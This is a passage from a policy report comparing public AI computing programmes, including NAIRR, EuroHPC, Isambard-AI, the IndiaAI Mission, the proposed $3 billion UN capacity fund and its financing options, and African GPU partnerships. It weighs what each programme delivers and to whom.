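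But users of the Indian scheme still have to pay part of the price. The hours in one British Gateway award would cost an Indian research group about $7,500. A funded start-up can easily pay that, but a university department with no cloud budget may not be able to pay anything. The Indian scheme therefore selects users partly by their ability to pay, while the British one selects them by their ability to write a convincing proposal. Interviewees told Davies and Vipra that India had found it hard to define who should qualify and to distribute the computing fairly.

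Several Chinese cities have used a similar method, offering vouchers that cut the cost of computing for AI start-ups and researchers by 40 to 50 per cent. Such schemes are easy to start where private companies already have spare GPUs. They would do much less in a country with few suppliers, because the subsidy would mostly raise the price of scarce chips.

### Comparing the designs

| Programme | Who owns and who pays | GPUs | How users get time |
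|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Federal agencies fund public machines; companies donate cloud time | 1,360 of the H100's generation on federal systems, January 2026, partly shared with other programmes | Free, after a three-page proposal |
| Empire AI | The state pays about two-thirds, universities and donors the rest | 96 H100s in the first machine, 2024; a larger one approved in 2025 | Through member institutions |
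| CalCompute | Not yet settled | None bought under the 2025 law | Not yet settled |
| EuroHPC | The EU pays half, participating countries the other half | About 24,000 in JUPITER and 11,912 in LUMI | Free for research, with half the time reserved for EU-wide use |
| British AI Research Resource | The state pays, and universities run the machines | 5,448 in Isambard-AI | Awards of fixed size |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private companies own the chips, and the state pays up to 40 per cent of the rent | About 38,000 on offer, late 2025 | Approved users pay about 75 cents an hour |

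Europe and Britain have the strongest record of installing public computing capacity, because their governments bought large machines and kept them for research. NAIRR has been better at bringing many kinds of resource together quickly. A single application to it can lead to access to a supercomputer, a commercial cloud or a closed model, and the pilot was running within three months of the order that created it. But NAIRR has less computing power than its range of resources suggests, and its supply depends on annual budgets and gifts. India's approach looks the most economical for a government that is unsure of demand, as long as poor but promising users get a larger discount.

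These judgements are about the delivery of computing, and they are much weaker evidence of the effect on research. A programme can keep every GPU busy and still change little if its users would have found chips elsewhere. Suppose a programme supports 100 projects, of which 70 would have gone ahead on other machines and 30 would never have started. The programme can accurately report that it supported 100 projects, but its effect is the 30 new ones plus any improvement in the other 70.

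The wording of NSF's September 2026 announcement reflects this uncertainty, crediting NAIRR with work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". The claim is plausible for a college with no GPUs, but less so for a laboratory that used NAIRR to save its own cloud budget. A list of successful projects can't show which ones would have gone ahead without NAIRR.

None of these programmes appears to have published an evaluation that compares its users with similar researchers who didn't get computing time. This is a large gap in the evidence, but it doesn't mean the programmes have failed. The studies of GPUs and citations give some reason to expect a modest benefit, and a student who learns to train a model on NAIRR has gained a skill even if the work doesn't lead to a paper.

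Several comparisons would be possible without redesigning the programmes. NAIRR's matching committee sometimes gives a project fewer hours than it requested because a machine is full. These cuts have little to do with a project's quality, so NSF could compare the affected teams with similar ones that received their full request. Britain's Innovator competition had a single closing date, and all its projects should have finished by mid-September 2026. If UKRI kept the reviewers' scores, it could now compare winners just above the cut-off with applicants just below it.

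NAIRR makes only about 360 awards a year, so an evaluation could more realistically detect early effects, such as first use of a GPU cluster, than a small change in citations. NSF requires the new operations centre to define how it will measure success, and the agency's 2027 budget request includes a unit to test better ways of funding research. The original task force wanted to spend $5 million a year on outside evaluation. A study at that price would take more than two-thirds of the operations centre's annual budget, so NSF would have to pay for it separately.

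## What international funds and partnerships have delivered

International programmes have supplied very little computing power so far. Researchers in the United States, Britain and the European Union can already apply for time on public machines, while most international funds are still raising money or choosing countries. A researcher in Malawi who needs GPUs this month would want to know whether each programme supplies compute now, who can use it, what it costs and who decides.

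### The United Nations proposal

In September 2024 a UN advisory body on AI called for a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". Its members wanted every country to have enough skills, data and computing to adapt models to local needs and take part in international work on AI. They found no existing fund with the size and mandate to pay for this. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took account of the proposed fund. The request, reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, excluded a tax or compulsory dues.

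Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, because a country with a few university servers can raise money in ways that a country with none cannot:

| Tier | Typical computing | Next step | Likely finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Very little, with unreliable power and internet | Build a minimum capacity and a national AI centre | Aid, philanthropy and the country's own budget |
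| 1: AI experimenters | Basic machines in universities or government | Add compute and choose priority sectors | Mostly the same |
| 2: AI ready | A national data centre or mid-sized cluster | Expand, and fund start-ups | Development banks and public–private partnerships |
| 3: AI-enabled | National platforms and advanced cloud services | Learn to train large models | The same, with more private money |
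| 4: AI developers | Enough to train leading models | Continue research and cooperation | Private shares and loans |

The tiers have no numerical thresholds for GPUs or engineers, so governments could dispute their placement. Placement would matter because the fund would start with the lowest tier. Some criteria are also much easier to meet than others. For example, a government could hire consultants to write a national AI strategy and appear closer to tier 1 without gaining any GPUs. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

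To leave tier 0, a country needs what Guterres called a "minimum irreducible capacity": some computing power, data, skilled people and ready-trained models, together with a national strategy and partners abroad. For the computing, he recommended a small local installation supplemented by rented cloud services. This fits the November 2026 finding of the UN's scientific panel, reported by the UN Innovation Network, that countries have several routes to AI capacity besides building frontier models.

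Guterres did not say how many GPUs the minimum should be, though he expected it to be similar in most countries at first. That would favour small states. A hundred GPUs would be generous for Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, but would make little difference in Ethiopia, which has more than 130 million.

### Who would pay

Guterres proposed that governments and foundations provide most of the fund's money. He also listed several ways to bring in other contributors:

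| Option | Who would pay | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Core grants | Governments and foundations | They pay into one pooled fund |
| Transaction contribution | Large technology companies | They donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions |
| Digital-asset contribution | Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services | They donate a small sum per transaction |
| Co-financing | Development banks first, recipient countries later | Banks lend alongside the fund's grants |
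| AI development bonds | Investors first, donor governments later | Investors supply cash now, and donors repay them over many years |
| Debt swaps | Creditor governments | They cancel debt if the borrower invests the same amount in AI |
| Support for local AI companies | Private investors and the fund | Grants cover part of the investors' risk |
| Gifts in kind | Companies, universities and governments | They give compute credits, training or data |

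If companies agreed to the transaction contribution and the transactions came to $4 trillion a year, it would raise between $400 million and $2 billion. But each company would have a reason to let the others pay, and could leave the scheme when its profits fell.

Guterres compared this option with the government-imposed charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency, since 2006. Although passengers have to pay it, the charge has brought in only about $130 million a year. At that rate, an AI fund would take about 23 years to raise $3 billion.

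Bonds would provide money sooner. Donors to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, and investors buy bonds backed by those pledges. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them. Guterres suggested similar bonds for data centres and training programmes. Like the compute bonds in ITS Rio's plan, they would suit training and buildings better than short-lived chips.

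A debt swap can help a government less than the amount cancelled suggests. If a creditor forgives $20 million and the borrower must spend $20 million on AI, the borrower's budget is no better off. The swap does let the government spend the money at home, for example on teachers and engineers, but it has to import GPUs and pay for them in dollars, as it would have done for the debt.

Support for local companies would come later. Guterres acknowledged that such support depends on investors making a return, which is unlikely until a country has the minimum capacity. He also described partnerships in which companies supply computing services at cost or below market rates in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers.

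How the fund paid out its money would matter as much as how it raised it. One option is to release grants only when a country meets agreed targets, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. That fund has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. The choice of target is critical for computing, because a government paid for installing 100 GPUs would get the money even if it then left them idle. Payments for hours used by universities and local companies would give it a reason to find users. The poorest countries would still need some money in advance.

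A steering committee would run the fund. It would include donors, UN bodies and representatives of the countries receiving money. Independent experts would assess proposals. Guterres wanted the fund to publish all contributions and decisions and to close once it had met its goals. Velasco and colleagues later recommended limiting any one donor's votes in this kind of fund, which Guterres hadn't proposed.

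### The $3 billion target

In July 2025 Guterres suggested starting with $1–3 billion, to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he called for $3 billion, the top of that range. He said this was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*. That is true only of the few companies with yearly revenue above $300 billion.

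The UN's $3 billion target looks even smaller beside spending on data centres. Early in 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast combined capital spending of more than $600 billion for the year, much of it for AI. At that rate, they spend $3 billion in less than two days. Anthropic's $21 billion order for Google's chips was seven times the UN target.

But $3 billion would go a long way in the countries the fund is meant for. The UN classes 92 of its members as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, have no coast or are small islands. Suppose they shared the money equally and each spent a quarter of its share on computing:

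$3 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $33 million for each country

$33 million ÷ 4 ≈ $8 million for computing

At the price Texas A&M is paying, $8 million would buy a cluster of about 140 GPUs, more than the 96 in the first machine shared by all of Empire AI's founding members. With a $1 billion fund, each country could buy about 46 GPUs. The other three-quarters of the money would pay for staff, data and training, without which the GPUs might go unused.

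No donor appears to have announced a contribution to the fund since the New Delhi speech. Guterres said there that governments had agreed to form a network for exchange and cooperation on building AI capacity, according to UN India. Such a network could match a university that has spare computing time with one that needs it, but the computers would still need funding.

Governments are interested in AI, which came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". He was talking about rules, not the fund, but his government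 is unlikely to be eager to donate to a fund that UN bodies help to run.

The fund is also about to lose its main advocate, Guterres, who is stepping down after ten years. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical for the UN's work on AI. The new Secretary-General could adopt the $3 billion target, lower it or drop it.

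Other large promises have the same weakness. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, 20 times the UN's target. Guterres noted that several recent announcements of AI funding didn't clearly identify its source. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the programmes announced so far.

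### The UN's existing digital fund

The UN launched a small fund for digital projects, the Digital Cooperation Fund, in 2023. By March 2026 it had received commitments of $8.6 million, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The commitments came from nine governments, including Germany, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, and three philanthropic organisations, including the Gates Foundation. The largest was $2 million. The fund's annual report gives no total for spending, so it isn't clear how much of the money has reached projects.

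None of those projects provides computing power. One kept experts and diplomats in touch while governments negotiated the creation of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Another produced safeguards for digital identity, payments and similar public systems, which nine countries are putting into practice. The fund also supports work with city mayors and an annual conference on open-source software. It hopes to raise another $7.5 million for the next stage of three of its projects, but none of that money would pay for GPUs.

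This work was useful, and it was what the donors gave their money for. But at $2 an hour, $8.6 million would rent 4.3 million GPU-hours, more than Shikoh Gitau estimates African researchers need in a year. A modest compute programme would therefore cost no more than UN donors have already given to digital projects.

The existing fund would need different rules to run such a programme. It pays UN agencies, while outside partners have to bring their own money and have no vote on projects. A university in Malawi could join a project but couldn't receive a grant to rent GPUs. In 2024, the advisory body found a similar problem with UN funds, which don't always pay national governments or other outside organisations directly.

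### African partnerships

The largest plan is the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched in Nairobi in February 2026. In October they met in Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery", according to UNDP (2026). They will study where AI could raise productivity in each country, prepare projects for financing and bring in investors. They intend to start with five countries and reach 20 by the end of 2027.

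The $10 billion is a target, to be reached by "orchestrating" $1 billion a year for a decade. Much of it would come from governments and investors who have not yet committed the money. The October announcement includes no figures for money paid or GPUs installed. Tanner's *AfDB and UNDP start deploying US$10b AI initiative for Africa* describes the initiative as having reached the deployment phase, but so far this seems to mean choosing countries and preparing projects.

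The initiative's expected results also call for caution. The partners say it can contribute to 25 million jobs and a $1 trillion increase in Africa's output by 2035. If $10 billion alone created all those jobs, each would cost only $400. The trillion dollars is the bank's projection for the spread of AI across the whole African economy, and most of that would depend on other people's investment.

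UNDP signed a separate agreement in early October 2026 with the GSMA, which represents mobile-phone companies. The agreement adds no GPUs by itself, but *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) lists better access to computing as one of its aims. The partners also want to develop African language models and turn early trials into services that can cover their own costs, according to Telecompaper's *UNDP and GSMA partner to foster African AI innovation*.

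Many African developers can't easily pay a foreign cloud company because they have no credit card. Mobile operators could help by selling GPU-hours in local currency through mobile money. Some operators also have a commercial interest in new data centres. The GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* cites estimates that African countries will need to more than double their hosting capacity by 2030, and MTN, a large African operator, has been looking for partners to build AI data centres and rent out the capacity.

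UNDP has helped at least one company use a supercomputer. Crane AI Labs, which works on African languages, processed Luganda on Leonardo, a European system in Italy. It was the first African language-technology company to run a model on such a system, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global*. The result is small, but the company got actual computing time without anyone having to build a data centre first. Other parts of the programme are less advanced. For example, an Italian company has "expressed interest" in supplying used phones and laptops for voice services that work offline.

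UNDP also runs a six-month programme to help African companies that already have working AI products expand. It plans to set up small computing centres called timbuktoo AI Compute Nodes. Tsado and Miller expect efficient, low-carbon designs to cut running costs by up to $600,000 a year, and they want the centres to train local technicians.

UNDP estimates the gap in African compute investment at $30 billion. At Texas A&M's price, that would buy about 500,000 GPUs, nearly 1,800 times as many as Gitau estimates researchers need. The two figures evidently measure different things, so a fund has to decide whether it will serve researchers or a whole digital economy before it can estimate how much money it needs.

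Current AI, the foundation that Martin Tisné started, has a wider remit. It launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with about $400 million in commitments from governments, companies and foundations, and aimed to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its founders wanted to pay for public datasets, open software and ways to hold AI developers to account. That work could make GPUs more useful to their owners, but laboratories without GPUs would still need another way to get them.

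### GPUs for rent in Africa

Private companies are closest to supplying GPUs in Africa. Cassava has opened an AI data centre in South Africa with Nvidia chips and planned five AI sites across the continent, according to TeckNexus' *African AI Data Centres*. It was installing 2,000 GPUs in February 2026 and plans to have 12,000 eventually, but it is less clear how many GPUs customers can use today.

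Three other companies announced a South African AI cloud in August 2026, with more than 400 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs. They expect it to deliver 7.2 exaflops, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*). That is about 18,000 trillion operations a second for each GPU, about 18 times the H100's rate for ordinary 16-bit numbers. The companies almost certainly used the B300's rate for 4-bit numbers with half the parameters skipped. A B300 does ordinary 16-bit work about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so for most training the site would equal roughly 1,000 H100s, well below the 7,300 you get by dividing 7.2 exaflops by the H100's 16-bit rate.

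AGH Cloud, a smaller service in Nigeria, supplied GPUs to AfriLabs, a network of African technology centres that needed to train a model for a project on gender bias in African-language data. Foreign clouds had queues of several weeks, charged in foreign currency and raised questions about sending data out of Nigeria. AGH Cloud's GPUs were in Nigeria and cost about 30 per cent less than the alternatives the team had considered, according to AfricaNewsAnalysis' *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI* (2026).

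The training job's computing time reportedly fell from 30 days to 18 hours, a 40-fold speedup. Moving a job to another country can't speed it up that much, so the team must have switched to more GPUs or much better ones. The price saving is more informative, although it comes from one customer. Alex Tsado, who founded the company behind AGH Cloud, also co-wrote some of the best-known estimates of Africa's shortage of computing. He knows the subject well, but he now has a commercial interest in selling GPU time.

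The partnerships and companies compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Structure | Money committed | Money paid | GPUs running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 10 Billion | Development bank and UN agency bring in other investors | Target of $1 billion a year for ten years | None reported in October 2026 | None reported |
| UNDP–GSMA | Cooperation agreement | Not stated | None reported | None of its own |
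| Current AI | Foundation with public and private donors | About $400 million at launch | Unclear | None of its own |
| Cassava | Private company using Nvidia's chips | Private investment | Enough to open a site in South Africa | Some, but the number is unclear |
| South African AI cloud | Three private companies | Not stated | Not stated | More than 400 announced |

### Offers from rival governments

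Governments also offer AI to other countries as part of their foreign policy. In *An Open Door*, CSIS once saw poorer countries as choosing mainly between the United States and China. By October 2026, it saw more options because India and the Gulf states were expanding what they offered (Dhanani, 2026, *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*).

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026, and 29 countries signed up, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). In September Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of large emerging economies. It would cover language models, applications and technical training, according to *China's AI push to the Global South* (CKGSB Knowledge, 2026). These plans offer models and skills more clearly than they offer GPUs. Anyone can already download China's open-weight models,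 so members would gain mostly training, contracts and a say in the organisation's work.

Hardware is more likely to come through Chinese companies. Huawei, ZTE and SenseTime have provided tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for digital projects abroad, including fibre-optic cables, surveillance cameras and AI for public services, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In return, China gets growing markets for its companies and more influence over international AI rules, according to *South-South cooperation*, an analysis by Sinolytics, a consultancy that specialises in China.

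The United States mainly offers to sell AI technology to other countries. Its AI Action Plan promised "full-stack" packages of American chips, software and models, and government lenders such as the Export-Import Bank are meant to make them easier to afford. Cheaper loans could help a great deal, since Lokshin found that expensive finance adds about 29 cents to a GPU-hour in developing countries. But buyers still have to repay the loans, and they remain dependent on American suppliers. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI* (2025) warned that selling ready-made packages could mean treating countries as clients when they want to be partners.

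American support may also come with a condition about China. The State Department drafted a letter telling dozens of countries that they couldn't join a US-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's framework. Reuters saw the draft, and Qi and Yin (2026) described it in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, published in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper that condemned the letter as coercion. The draft could change before anyone sends it, but if the policy took effect, a country that joined the Chinese organisation for its training courses could lose access to American finance for GPUs.

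American companies have more money to invest than any of these government programmes. Microsoft has committed about $50 billion to AI infrastructure in the Global South by the end of the decade, according to Ratna in *India, AI and America’s new 'Global South' strategy*. That is almost 17 times the UN target. Microsoft expects the data centres it funds to make money, so most of the investment will probably go where customers can pay, and little to countries in tier 0.

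India presents itself as a partner for other developing countries. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026), written before the New Delhi summit, described it as a chance to test and formalize new kinds of cooperation. India has useful experience to share, especially in renting private GPUs cheaply to approved users, but it built that scheme for its own researchers and companies. In return for its help, India would probably gain customers for its software industry and support for its claim to speak for poorer countries on AI.

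The Gulf states can offer money and cheap energy. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa, where it would gain business partners and political influence. A country that rents computing from the Emirates may also have to accept some of the conditions the United States attaches to the Emirates' chips.

More suppliers should give poorer countries more bargaining power. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the Emirates that few countries can be fully independent in AI, but they don't have to rely on the United States or China. This works only if they can switch suppliers and no supplier makes them agree to avoid the others.

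### What a researcher could use today

The researcher in Malawi would get these answers to the four questions:

| Arrangement | Compute now? | For whom? | At what price? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN fund | No | Mainly countries in tiers 0 and 1 | Grants | A committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients |
| Digital Cooperation Fund | No | UN agencies and their projects | Grants | Its steering committee |
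| AI 10 Billion | None reported | Five countries at first | Not set | The bank, UNDP and investors |
| UNDP–GSMA | No | African AI developers | Not set | The two partners |
| Leonardo | Yes | At least one African company so far | Not stated | The supercomputer's public owners |
| Current AI | Not its main purpose | Public-interest projects | Grants | The foundation |
| Cassava and AGH Cloud | Yes | Customers who can pay | Commercial; 30% below the alternatives in one case | The companies |
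| China's organisation | No clear offer | Member states | Not set | Its members, with China in the lead |
| American export packages | Yes, for sale | Approved buyers | Commercial, perhaps with cheaper loans | American companies and officials |
| India and the Gulf states | Mostly still to come | Partner countries | Depends on the deal | Mostly the country offering it |

The African companies can supply GPUs soonest, but they need customers who can pay. The proposed UN fund has no money yet, but it is the only arrangement here that would clearly reserve places for recipient countries on the committee that allocates funding. A donor could combine the two approaches by paying African cloud companies for GPU-hours and letting a committee of local researchers decide who gets them. This would also give the companies the steady demand they need to keep their chips in use.

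AI 10 Billion could try this in its first five countries without waiting for large investors. At $2 an hour, $200,000 for each country would buy 500,000 GPU-hours in total, four times what Gitau thinks all of Africa's researchers have now. The total of $1 million would be a thousandth of the $1 billion the initiative hopes to raise each year. If the bank and UNDP published how many hours were used and who used them, other donors could decide whether to pay for more.
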